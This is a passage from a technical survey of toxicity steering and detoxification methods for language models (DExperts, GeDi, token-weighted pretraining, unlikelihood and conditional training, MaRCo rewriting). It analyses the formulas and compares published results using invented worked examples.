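DExperts is still a common baseline. For example, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) compares it with other methods on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (May 2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the detoxification experiment on a smaller scale. They steered GPT-2 Small with the original small experts and generated one 20-token continuation per prompt. They lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty because the text had become repetitive. The share of continuations scoring below 0.5 on Perspective was 95.8% without steering and 100% with it.

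The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. In the original experiment with small experts, 11.8% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation out of 25, so at least one continuation in about 200 was toxic. A sample of a few hundred prompts could easily produce no toxic continuations, and Surana and colleagues don't report their sample size. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective may also have improved the score, since *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that a later version gave the same continuations lower toxicity scores.

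Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements that express prejudice against 13 minority groups without slurs or swearing. On these prompts, 98.5% of the continuations were safe. The failures included stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and compliments that implied an insult. Surana and colleagues suggest that the anti-expert had seen too few such examples, since it learned mainly from openly toxic comments. That is plausible, but they didn't test unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so the figure may be lower just because the prompts were harder. They also point out that Perspective may miss implicit hate, in which case the true failure rate would be higher than 1.5%.

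Steering increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long as running one, and Liu and colleagues measured a factor of 3.6 with three large models. The tenfold increase probably comes from the way Surana and colleagues ran the models. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. The continuations there could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which at the earlier speed would by itself have raised the time to 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues attribute the rise to extra work on difficult prompts, but DExperts performs the same computation for each token whatever the text.

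A comparison across languages revealed larger weaknesses. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used DExperts and a related method, Goodtriever, to steer mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. Goodtriever uses the same formula but replaces the two fine-tuned models with two collections of stored text, one toxic and one non-toxic. It finds similar passages in each collection and predicts the next token from what followed them.

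In six languages with plenty of training text, including English, Spanish and Russian, DExperts reduced the average maximum toxicity by 28% and Goodtriever reduced it by 38%. In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where the comments were translated from English, DExperts reduced it by 13% and Goodtriever by 31%.

DExperts improved greatly when the comments were more varied. At first, every language had translations of the same comments. When Pozzobon and colleagues instead translated different comments into each language, DExperts' reduction in Arabic, Hindi and Korean rose to 43%. They explain that fine-tuned models can transfer what they learn in one language to the others.

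The fine-tuning was also less stable. DExperts needed a tenth of the original learning rate, and changing the order in which languages were added to the training data changed the toxicity of its output in each language by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.03 for Goodtriever. The log-ratios must therefore have changed too, which suggests that a token's score depends partly on how the models were fine-tuned, not only on the comments.

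### Steering with fixed word scores

DExperts has to run two additional models, the expert and the anti-expert, because they score each token in context. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a table that gives each token one fixed score, so the word "idiot" has the same score in an insult as in the title of Dostoevsky's novel.

To build the table, they count how often each token occurs in toxic and non-toxic text. They then compute the token's log-odds in each class and divide the difference by its standard error. At each generation step, they take the base model's 100 most probable tokens and add 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores for the wanted class. Context still affects which tokens are candidates, but it no longer affects their scores.

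An and colleagues compared this method with DExperts by steering towards both toxic and non-toxic text and classifying the results with GPT-4o. The fixed scores were slightly more accurate, at 78.3% against 76.9% for DExperts. Their recall, the share of texts aimed at a class (presumably the toxic one) that GPT-4o assigned to that class, was much lower, at 38.5% against 58.3%. Their F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was also lower, at 0.552 against 0.585.

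Much of the steering therefore seems possible with vocabulary alone, though scores that depend on context help produce the wanted class more often. The two methods also change the logits differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Still, it makes successful steering weaker evidence that a method scores each token accurately in its context.

An and colleagues also checked that steering depends on which fixed score each token has. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points for reading level and by 25 to 36 points for politeness.

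In the toxicity table, the token most strongly associated with toxic text is "you", which scores 39.7, higher than every insult and swear word. "Her" scores 29.2, while "black" and "woman" score about 15, close to the 16.9 of "idiot". The most non-toxic tokens include digits, "government" and "company". The scores apparently reflect the difference between conversation and news as well as toxicity, much as the anti-expert-only score mixes toxicity with the difference between comments and web pages.

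Dividing by the standard error makes this worse, because the score then measures how certain the difference is instead of how large. Suppose a common word occurs 22,000 times in toxic text and 16,000 times in an equal amount of non-toxic text. Its log-odds differ by only 0.3, but its score is about 31. An insult that occurs 200 times in toxic text and 10 times in non-toxic text has a log-odds difference of 3.0 but a score of only about 9.

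## What changes when a steering score becomes a loss weight

DExperts runs three models for every token it generates, because it computes its scores during generation. Someone training the base model could instead compute the same scores once, on the training text, and use them as token weights. Under ideal conditions, the trained model would produce the steered probabilities without the expert or anti-expert. Real training text doesn't meet these conditions, and using the score as a weight causes problems that steering with it doesn't.

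### What weighted training produces in theory

Take one context, meaning all the text before a position. Let p(x) be the share of cases in the training data in which token x comes next, w(x) the weight of that token in that context, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The context adds this amount to the loss, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

−Σ p(x) × w(x) × log q(x)

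The values of q(x) must add up to one, so the model can give one token more probability only by taking it from others. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one token to another no longer reduces the loss. This requires p(x) × w(x) / q(x) to be the same for every token, and therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) × w(x)

If every weight is 1, the model reproduces the data. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives this as the reason to prefer equal weights when data is unlimited. It describes unequal weights as a way of editing the data, since a weight of 0 removes a token, a weight between 0 and 1 makes it rarer, and a weight above 1 makes it more common.

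Now let the weight be the ratio that DExperts uses:

w(x) = [P(x | context, non-toxic) / P(x | context, toxic)]^α

The ideal trained model is then given by the DExperts formula, with the distribution of the training data in place of the base model's distribution. In the invented example below, only three words can follow "You are a complete", and α is 1.

| | beginner | stranger | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
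| Training data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Non-toxic model | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Toxic model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Data × weight | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Ideal trained model | 0.662 | 0.331 | 0.007 |

The weights reduce the probability of "idiot" from 10% to 0.7%. This is lower than its 4% probability in non-toxic text because the ratio compares non-toxic text with toxic text, not with the training data, which mixes the two. In this example, five sixths of the texts that begin this way are non-toxic and the rest are toxic.

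GeDi's score has a similar justification. Suppose each token's weight is the probability that the text up to and including that token is non-toxic. By Bayes' rule, this is 0.89 for "beginner" and "stranger" and 0.33 for "idiot". Multiplying each token's probability in the data by its weight and rescaling gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, which are exactly the non-toxic model's probabilities. This works only with the correct prior and without GeDi's length normalisation.

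Both results assume that the model can fit every context separately and that the data contains many continuations of each. The problems below mostly follow from the formulas when these assumptions fail, and experiments have tested only some of these problems.

### Weights must be comparable between positions

A factor that all candidate tokens at a position share has no effect in steering, but in training it determines how much that position counts compared with the rest of the corpus.

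If the DExperts expert's logits at one position were all 2 higher, the steering would be identical, but a loss weight computed from the raw logits with α = 1 would be e², or about 7.4, times as large. Converting the logits to log-probabilities first removes this difference.

The running class probability has a shared factor that is harder to remove. In "You are a complete idiot today", the running probability would give "today" a weight of 0.016, compared with 1.11 from the word's log-ratio. Every word that could follow "idiot" would get a similarly low weight. Although this shared factor cancels in theory, a real model uses the same parameters for all contexts, so it would learn very little from text that follows an insult. It might then predict poorly after a user's abusive message.

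Weights from log-ratios also have a shared factor, though a smaller one. In the example above, the average weight after "You are a complete" is 0.96 + 0.48 + 0.01 = 1.45, compared with 1 where the two models agree. The weighting would therefore put somewhat more emphasis on contexts where insults are likely. Dividing each weight by the average for its position would correct this, but estimating that average requires a model of the training data as well as the two models of comments.

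### Most contexts occur only once

The derivation compares different continuations of the same context. In real text, the exact words leading up to the middle of a comment probably occur nowhere else, so that context has only one continuation. If that continuation is "idiot", the context adds −w × log q(idiot) to the loss. This term is smallest when the model gives "idiot" a probability of 1, whether the weight w is 0.1 or 10.

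A weight therefore controls only the size of the training update from that position. A training step raises the logit of the observed token in proportion to w × (1 − q), where q is the model's probability for that token, and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to w times that token's probability. A weight of zero removes both changes, so masking "idiot" doesn't make the word less likely in that context. Its probability falls only if the model learns from similar contexts where other words came next and kept their weight.

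*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which this kind of generalisation was strong. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on facts about invented authors. Before fine-tuning, 57.5% of the model's answers contained an author's name, because it copied names from the questions. The figure was 34.3% after ordinary training, but only 4.1% when the researchers masked the names in training. Masking presumably reduced the figure so far because sentences with "he" or "she" in the same place kept their full weight. The texts were all short and similar, so the effect may be weaker in a corpus of ordinary web pages.

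### Parts of words and later text

A tokenizer often splits a word into several tokens. Suppose it splits "idiot" into "id" and "iot". The toxic and non-toxic models give "id" different probabilities, so its log-ratio might be 3. After "id", both models give "iot" a probability near 1, so its log-ratio is close to zero and its weight is close to 1.

The log-ratio is correct, because the second half of the word adds no new evidence. This is enough for steering, since a method that prevents the first half never has to deal with the second. But a model trained with these weights would learn to finish insults that it seldom starts, and a prompt ending in "You are a complete id" could still lead it to complete the word. The same applies to set phrases such as "waste of space", where most of the evidence probably falls on "waste". To cover a whole insult, a training method would have to extend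 the low weight from the first token to the rest, and the log-ratio doesn't show where to stop.

Evidence for an attribute can also appear too early, before the sentence shows whether it has that attribute. With α = 1, the log-ratio of 0.6 for "complete" gives the word a weight of 0.55 even in "You are a complete gentleman".

Steering scores each token before the later text has been written. Training text is already complete, so a score that uses only the preceding words discards useful information. For example, "Idiot" gets the same log-ratio in "Idiot is what he called me, so I reported him" and "Idiot is what you are, and everyone knows it", although only the second sentence insults the reader. A classifier that uses the whole sentence can distinguish the two.

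With unlimited data, this difference wouldn't matter either. If weights depend on the whole text, the ideal model multiplies each token's data probability by the average weight of the texts where it follows that context. Giving non-toxic texts a weight of 1 and toxic texts a weight of 0 therefore gives the same ideal model as weighting each token by the running probability of the non-toxic class. With limited data, the average is a poor guide to individual texts, and the log-ratio would reduce the weight of "Idiot" in the victim's report as much as in the insult.

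### Rare tokens can get enormous weights

If a token is e⁵ times as probable under the non-toxic model as under the toxic one, then with α = 2 its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In a batch of 64,000 tokens where every other token has weight 1, this token would account for about a quarter of the total weight.

DExperts avoids extreme ratios by considering only candidate tokens that are plausible under the base model. This filter is not available in training, because every token in the corpus needs a weight, including misspellings, foreign names and fragments of computer code. Two models fine-tuned on online comments give their least reliable ratios on tokens like these.

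Errors in these ratios raise the average weight even when positive and negative errors are equally common, because exponentiation increases some weights by far more than it reduces others. Suppose a group of tokens is neutral, with true log-ratios of zero, but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 2, the average weight of these tokens is e², or 7.4, instead of 1. The weighting would thus make a model learn most from text whose ratios the two scoring models estimate poorly.

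One remedy is to clamp the weights to a fixed range, as some preference-training methods do. Helm and colleagues used other remedies when they trained Llama-3 8B to handle texts of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. They scored each token by the absolute difference between its log-probabilities with a long and a short context. They did not exponentiate this difference, and they scaled the scores to average 1 in each text. Each final weight was three quarters the usual weight of 1 plus one quarter the scaled score.

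Training only on the fifth of tokens with the highest scores raised the average result on long-text tests from 67.1 to 68.5, but lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with short questions, from 63.4 to 60.2. The mixed weights gave 67.6 on the long-text tests and 62.9 on MMLU. The drop on MMLU is partly because the long and short contexts are identical for the first 8,000 tokens of each text. Those tokens all scored zero, so the stricter method never trained on them.

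For toxicity, these remedies would remove much of the intended effect. If the example's weights were scaled to average 1 and then made up only a quarter of the final weight, the ideal probability of "idiot" would be 7.7% instead of 0.7%. Also, if a text were toxic throughout and every token had a weight of 0.1, dividing by the text's average would restore them all to 1.

### Masks, soft weights, penalties and labels

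Soft weights, which can take any positive value, are one of several ways to train on text that contains unwanted words. The table shows the probabilities that an ideal model would learn from the same example under each of four methods.

| Training method | Treatment of "idiot" | beginner | stranger | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | weight 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Loss masking | weight 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
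| Soft weights | weight 0.1, others 1.6 | 0.662 | 0.331 | 0.007 |
| Penalty training | weight −1 | towards 0.667 | towards 0.333 | towards 0 |
| Conditional training | weight 1, after a label | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.040 |

Loss masking is the safest of the four when the scores are unreliable, because the largest possible error is to learn nothing from a harmless token. Unlike removing a document, it also keeps the masked words visible as context. This may help later safety training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models learned to refuse questions about a removed subject better after token-level filtering than after document filtering.

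The simplest form of penalty training has a loss with no minimum. With a weight of −1, "idiot" adds 0.1 × log q(idiot) to the loss, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already very unlikely word even less likely, possibly degrading everything else the model has learned. The gradient on the word's logit is proportional to 1 − q, so it is largest when q is near zero and reducing it further has almost no benefit.

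The usual solution is unlikelihood training, which uses a loss of −log(1 − q) for each marked token. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient on the logit is proportional to q, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes improbable. In the example, unlikelihood training has the same ideal result as masking, but the two differ in contexts that occur only once, where unlikelihood training lowers the token's probability and masking does nothing.

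The same property makes classifier errors more harmful. If a classifier wrongly marks the word "gay" or a phrase in African-American English, masking only removes some training, while unlikelihood training makes the word or phrase less likely. Wang and colleagues found their unlikelihood version more sensitive to such errors, so they used it only on sentences their classifier scored above 0.99.

Conditional training weights every token equally. It puts a label before each training passage, and a user then generates text under the label "non-toxic". The model can still learn grammar and facts from toxic passages. The disadvantage in the example is that "idiot" keeps its 4% share, because the word occurs that often in non-toxic text.

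However, a conditionally trained model also gives the probabilities under "toxic", so it can provide its own token log-ratios. Applying the DExperts formula with α = 1, using the model's "non-toxic" output as both base and expert and its "toxic" output as anti-expert, would reduce the probability of "idiot" to about 0.3%. The model is the same kind as GeDi's guide, except that it also generates the text. It could score finished text too, without a separate expert and anti-expert.

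Wang and colleagues object that conditional training still teaches a model to write toxic text, which an attacker with access to its weights could bring out by manipulating the labels. Masking reduces how much the model is trained to write such text.

### Five methods for pretraining with preference scores

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared versions of these methods by training models from scratch. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For toxicity, they scored the training text with Detoxify, a classifier trained on the same Jigsaw collection that DExperts used. The score s is the probability that a sentence is toxic.

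| Method | Treatment of the text | Unit that receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drop documents with a high average s | Document |
| Conditional training | Put a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence | Sentence |
| Unlikelihood training | Lower the probability of every token in a "bad" sentence | Sentence |
| Reward-weighted regression | Multiply the loss by exp(−s / β) | Sentence |
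| Advantage-weighted regression | Multiply the loss by exp((−s − V) / β) | Sentence, with an adjustment for each token |

Smaller values of β make the weights more unequal. V is the model's prediction of −s at each token. None of the five methods uses a log-ratio, and only advantage-weighted regression gives different weights to different tokens in a sentence.

Conditional training worked best. In 4,096 samples generated without a prompt, it reduced the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also slightly improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering gave the second-lowest toxicity. Korbak and colleagues also found that labels worked much better on individual sentences than on whole documents, which suggests that locating the unwanted text more precisely helps.

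Detoxify both labeled the training text and scored the results, so some of the 13-fold improvement may come from the model avoiding whatever it flags, including false positives.

Unlikelihood training also greatly reduced toxicity and was the most resistant to hostile prompts. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would produce offensive text. The best prompt it found gave an average toxicity of 0.96 with the ordinary model, 0.16 with the conditional model and 0.008 with the unlikelihood model. But the unlikelihood model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage, so its toxicity may have been low partly because it was generally unable to continue text.

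The threshold probably contributed to this. A sentence counted as "bad" if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.078% probability of being toxic. That must have included many harmless sentences, and the method then lowered the probability of every word in them. Conditional training used an even lower threshold, 0.056%, but a mislabeled harmless sentence does less damage there because the model still learns from its words.

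### Why the weighted methods did poorly

Of the five methods, the two weighted regressions are the closest to using DExperts scores as weights. They lowered toxicity only slightly and noticeably reduced the models' general ability. Because of the settings used, this is much weaker evidence against soft weights than it appears.

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the weights in reward-weighted regression ranged only from exp(−1), or 0.37, to 1. An ideal model would therefore have made even a certainly toxic sentence at most 2.7 times rarer relative to a harmless one. The weights in the invented example above, by contrast, differ by a factor of 16.

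For personal information such as email addresses, the weights hardly varied. The score was the number of such items per character and β was 10, so a sentence with one item in every ten characters would get a weight of exp(−0.01), or 0.99.

The loss of ability may also come from fewer training updates. Korbak and colleagues tuned the batch size separately for each method and chose 1,024 for both weighted regressions in the toxicity experiment, compared with 64 for the others. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the weighted ones received a sixteenth as many updates. The researchers selected β for its balance of toxicity and ability, so stronger weights may have performed worse, but a test with equal batch sizes would be more convincing.

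Advantage-weighted regression shows another difficulty with per-token weights. It sets each token's weight by comparing the sentence's final score with the score the model predicted at that token. In "You are a complete idiot today", the prediction should be good until "idiot", but the final score is bad, so the harmless opening words lose weight. After the insult the prediction is also bad, so the weight for "today" returns to near 1. The running class probability would instead penalise the end of the sentence rather than the beginning. The token log-ratio is better than either at separating "idiot" from the words around it, but Korbak and colleagues didn't test it.

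### Labels from the start of training

Labels worked better when the model saw them throughout pretraining. For personal information, Korbak and colleagues reached a score of 0.0013 this way (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when they introduced the labels halfway through and 0.0023 when they introduced them for the last tenth.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) supports this with larger models. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training even though the material is harmless. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time if the tags were present in pretraining, but about 30% if they appeared only in a later fine-tuning stage.

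The same study's results are a reason to keep some harmful material in the training data. Training only on the safest documents raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't seen enough unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. Adding harmful documents that they had rewritten with explanations and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%.

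Labels can reduce toxicity without describing it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) conditions models on the web addresses of their training documents. Generating text under Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, and the effect was larger than in a model trained without addresses. Nobody has to score the text, but this method ties lower toxicity to an encyclopedia's style.

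### When the context contradicts the label

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why an explicit label might make a model more robust. An ordinary model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, so its prediction is a mixture:

P(x | context) = P(x | context, non-toxic) × P(non-toxic | context) + P(x | context, toxic) × P(toxic | context)

Whoever writes the context can change the share of texts that are toxic. In the example with "You are a complete", one sixth of the texts are toxic and "idiot" has a probability of 10%. If abusive earlier sentences raised the toxic share to 90% without changing either class-conditional model's predictions, the probability of "idiot" would rise to 36%. Under a fixed "non-toxic" label, it would stay at 4%. A model trained with soft weights would also keep the probability low, but it would rise from 0.7% to 3.5%.

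This is the ideal case, but a real model may give a label less influence than the text around it. Korbak and colleagues found that even their conditional models wrote more toxic text with each round of hostile prompts. Castillo and colleagues therefore keep the labels out of the text. A separate part of their model processes the labels, and the part that generates text can read the result but can't change it. They also replace "good" and "bad" with 844 labels for features of the coming passage, which they derived from patterns in another model's internal states.

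They steered a version with 3 billion parameters towards various concepts, then added text designed to cancel the steering. Under one automated attack, the model kept 92% of its steering effect, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model steered by instructions in its prompt, kept 26%. The result also held at 400 million parameters, where they compared their design with a conventional model of similar size trained on the same data. But the concepts came from a general steering benchmark, so the experiment doesn't measure toxicity directly.

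The design has drawbacks. The larger model scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an older model of similar size. Castillo and colleagues attribute the difference to repeating the same data almost ten times, which they did to reduce the computation needed for labeling. They estimate that labeling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. Also, an attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers could remove most of the steering.

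### Scores from the model's own labels

Maini and colleagues use their warning tag to score text as well as to label it. During generation, their method keeps several possible continuations and computes the probability that the next token after each would be the tag. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. The model generating the text has learned to predict the tag, so no second model is necessary.

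This score resembles the running class probability more than the token log-ratio, since it describes all the text so far. It also depends on the text's length. In training, tags made up about 5% of the positions in a harmful passage, so less than 1% of harmful 100-token passages would have no tags. A model that has learned this pattern should classify a long text without tags as safe almost regardless of its content.

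The search is largely unaffected because it compares continuations that are equally long and equally free of tags, so their order stays the same. But if the score were used as a weight on untagged training text, an insult on the first line would be scored as much more harmful than the same insult a page later.

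## Finding toxic words in finished text with MaRCo

*Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind DExperts to finished text. Its method, MaRCo (mask and replace with context), compares an expert with an anti-expert to find words that may make a sentence toxic, then uses the same two models to replace them. The first step scores the position a word occupies, so any other word there would get the same score. It therefore doesn't quite fit what a training method needs, although a training corpus is also finished text.

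### Masking and refilling

MaRCo uses three copies of BART, a model with 139 million parameters that reads a whole sentence with some tokens masked and writes out the complete sentence. Hallinan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy, the expert, on 1 million non-toxic Jigsaw comments and another, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones. They left the third, the base model, unchanged.

MaRCo finds suspicious words by hiding one token at a time. The expert and the anti-expert each give a probability to every token that could fill the gap, and MaRCo computes a distance between the two sets of probabilities. It divides each distance by the sentence's average distance and masks every token whose result is above 1.2.

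For the second step, the base model reads the original sentence while the other two read the masked version. MaRCo combines them much as DExperts does:

steered logit = base logit + α₁ × expert logit − α₂ × anti-expert logit

The base model mostly copies the original, so a masked word returns unless the other two models strongly favour a replacement. For one dataset, Hallinan and colleagues list α₁ as 1.5 and α₂ as 4.25. *XDetox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the refilling step, lists 4.25 for the expert and 1.5 for the anti-expert. The *XDetox* weights are almost certainly right, because if they were swapped, a word to which all three models gave a high probability would lose to words to which they all gave a low one.

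### A distance that doesn't depend on the word

The formula for the distance, with both sums running over the whole vocabulary, is

distance = ½ Σ P(x | toxic) × log [P(x | toxic) / P(x | non-toxic)] + ½ Σ P(x | non-toxic) × log [P(x | non-toxic) / P(x | toxic)]

This is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, although Hallinan and colleagues call it the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares the two distributions directly and has no upper limit, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

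This makes the distance sensitive to very small probabilities, which models estimate poorly. Suppose the toxic model gives an insult a probability of 10%. The insult adds 0.23 to the distance if the non-toxic model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.58 if it gives one in a million. In a true Jensen-Shannon divergence, the insult would add 0.032 and 0.035, respectively.

With either formula, the distance measures how much the two models disagree about which tokens could fill the gap, regardless of the word actually in the sentence. If r(x) is the log-ratio of token x at the gap, the distance is half the difference between the average of r(x) under the toxic model and its average under the non-toxic model.

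An earlier method for changing the style of a text did take the existing word into account. Malmi, Severyn and Rothe (2020), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models*, take the probability of the best replacement under a model of the wanted style and subtract the probability of the existing words. They reduce this score if a model of the original style also gives the replacement a higher probability than the existing words.

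Suppose we hide "beginner" in the harmless sentence "He is a complete beginner at chess", and only three words fit the gap. The two models give these words the same invented probabilities as they did after "You are a complete" in the earlier example. The table shows how each method would score the position, depending on which word the sentence contained. The log-ratio is the usual one, except that the models also see the words after the gap.

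| Word in the sentence | Non-toxic model | Toxic model | MaRCo's distance | Two-sided log-ratio | Malmi and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beginner | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0 |
| novice | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0.12 |
| idiot | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.60 |

If the average distance in the sentence were 0.15, MaRCo would mask "beginner" because its normalised distance would be 3.3. The other two scores mark "beginner" as harmless and "idiot" as toxic.

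The mistake does no damage, because the refilling step considers the original word. With an expert weight of 4.25 and an anti-expert weight of 1.5, the two models multiply the odds of "beginner" over "idiot" by about 130,000. If the sentence contained "idiot", the base model might give odds of 1,000 to 1 for copying it, which MaRCo's temperature of 2.5 would reduce to about 16 to 1. MaRCo would therefore replace "idiot" with "beginner", but would keep "beginner" if it were the original word.

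Hallinan and colleagues say MaRCo detected "cotton" as a sign of toxicity when it replaced the word with "up" in "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", a racist reference to slavery. But the masking step would have computed the same distance at that position if the last word had been "fruit", so any recognition of "cotton" itself must have happened during refilling.

Dividing by the sentence average also means that some token will exceed 1.2 times the average unless the distances in the sentence are nearly equal, even if the whole sentence is harmless. This matters little for MaRCo, which only rewrites sentences already known to be toxic, but it would matter more for a training corpus, where most sentences are harmless. The division also limits how many tokens can be flagged, because fewer than five sixths of a sentence's tokens can exceed the threshold, however toxic the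 sentence is.

### What the surrounding words reveal

Using the text on both sides of the gap should help with sentences that a left-to-right score gets wrong, such as the earlier "Idiot is what he called me, so I reported him".

But the surrounding text can also cause MaRCo to miss an insult. Suppose again that the tokenizer splits "idiot" into "id" and "iot". Both models can predict a hidden "iot" from "id", and they can probably predict a hidden "id" from "iot". Both distances would then be small, and MaRCo might mask neither token. A left-to-right log-ratio would at least catch "id". Malmi and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding up to four tokens together.

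Several insults in one sentence could cause a similar failure. If one swear word is visible, even the non-toxic model may give another one nearby a higher probability, so the two models' predictions for the hidden word differ less. In one of Lee and colleagues' test comments, MaRCo replaced one swear word and left the one beside it, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### How well the rewriting worked

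Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three collections of mostly subtle toxicity. MAgr contains remarks that people reported on a blog about microaggressions, everyday comments that express a bias. SBF contains offensive posts from a Reddit forum about microaggressions, and DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier.

The MaRCo paper compares its method with two other rewriting methods. CondBERT masks words according to the weights that a simple classifier gives each word regardless of context. ParaGeDi paraphrases the whole sentence and steers the paraphrase with a class-conditional language model, as GeDi does. The table gives the average Perspective score on the test sets.

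| Dataset | Sentences | Original | CondBERT | ParaGeDi | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAgr | 298 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| SBF | 114 | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| DynaHate | 2,011 | 0.578 | 0.293 | 0.323 | 0.277 |

MaRCo's advantage over CondBERT is small here. Crowdworkers found a larger one. They judged MaRCo's rewrite less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, MaRCo scored between 0.936 and 0.954, slightly below CondBERT and above ParaGeDi. MaRCo's rewrites had the lowest perplexity.

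An independent test gave a different ranking. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) used another toxicity classifier. Depending on the dataset, it classified 70% to 82% of MaRCo's rewrites as non-toxic, compared with 90% to 92% for ParaGeDi and 92% to 98% for CondBERT. Five annotators also ranked CondBERT's rewrites the least toxic on two of the three datasets, though they saw only 20 texts from each.

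Differences in the kind of toxicity tested may explain part of the conflict. Bhan and colleagues used only texts already classified as toxic. This may have excluded the subtlest cases, where Hallinan and colleagues found MaRCo's lead was largest. Lee and colleagues also tested 10,000 openly toxic Jigsaw comments, and the average toxicity of MaRCo's output was 0.294, against 0.199 for CondBERT's. A list of offensive words seems to be enough to find obvious insults, and better at it than MaRCo.

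### Changing only the masks

Hallinan and colleagues didn't test the masking step separately, for example by comparing it with random masks. Lee and colleagues came closest to such a test. They kept MaRCo's refilling models but masked the tokens that contributed most to a toxicity classifier's decision, using a method called DecompX to trace each token's contribution.

Their full method also generates several rewrites and keeps the least toxic, so the version without this selection gives the fairer comparison. A higher BLEU score means that more of the original wording remains.

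| Test set | Toxicity, MaRCo's masks | Toxicity, classifier's masks | BLEU, MaRCo's masks | BLEU, classifier's masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAgr | 0.141 | 0.110 | 0.748 | 0.779 |
| SBF | 0.178 | 0.147 | 0.708 | 0.755 |
| DynaHate | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| Jigsaw | 0.294 | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.692 |

Text produced with the classifier's masks was 17% to 32% less toxic than text produced with MaRCo's, and closer to the original. Masking more words could explain the lower toxicity, but it would normally preserve less of the wording, so the classifier probably chose better words to mask. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Lee and colleagues tuned its threshold for each dataset but left MaRCo's at 1.2.

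Bhan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different refilling model. They also chose words by their contribution to a classifier's decision, and their rewrites were less toxic than MaRCo's and closer in meaning to the original on all three datasets.

Comparing two models still works better than using one. Malmi and colleagues tested this on joining two sentences into one, which requires replacing the boundary between them. Their method produced the exact reference sentence 12.65% of the time, but only 2.14% without the model of the original style. With only a model of the wanted style, the method may, for example, replace a rare name with a common one. DExperts also did worse without its expert.

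### Comparison with words that people marked

A direct test would compare the words a method flags from its scores with the words human readers marked as toxic. Precision would be the share of flagged words that readers also marked, and recall the share of marked words that the method flagged. No published study appears to report either figure for scores from GeDi, DExperts or MaRCo.

Suitable data exists. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) uses human-marked passages to compare word lists, fine-tuned models and methods that extract the reasons for a classifier's decision. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that a model trained on marked passages reached a precision of 65.74% and a recall of 85.54% in a competition on the same task. The model flagged words in 295 comments where the annotators had marked none, but almost all of these comments had high toxicity scores, so some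 of the false alarms may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic.

Scores from a classifier trained without word-level labels are probably a fairer comparison for likelihood scores. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares several such scores on English hate speech. The best, based on the classifier's attention weights, had an F1 score of 0.60 against the words annotators marked.

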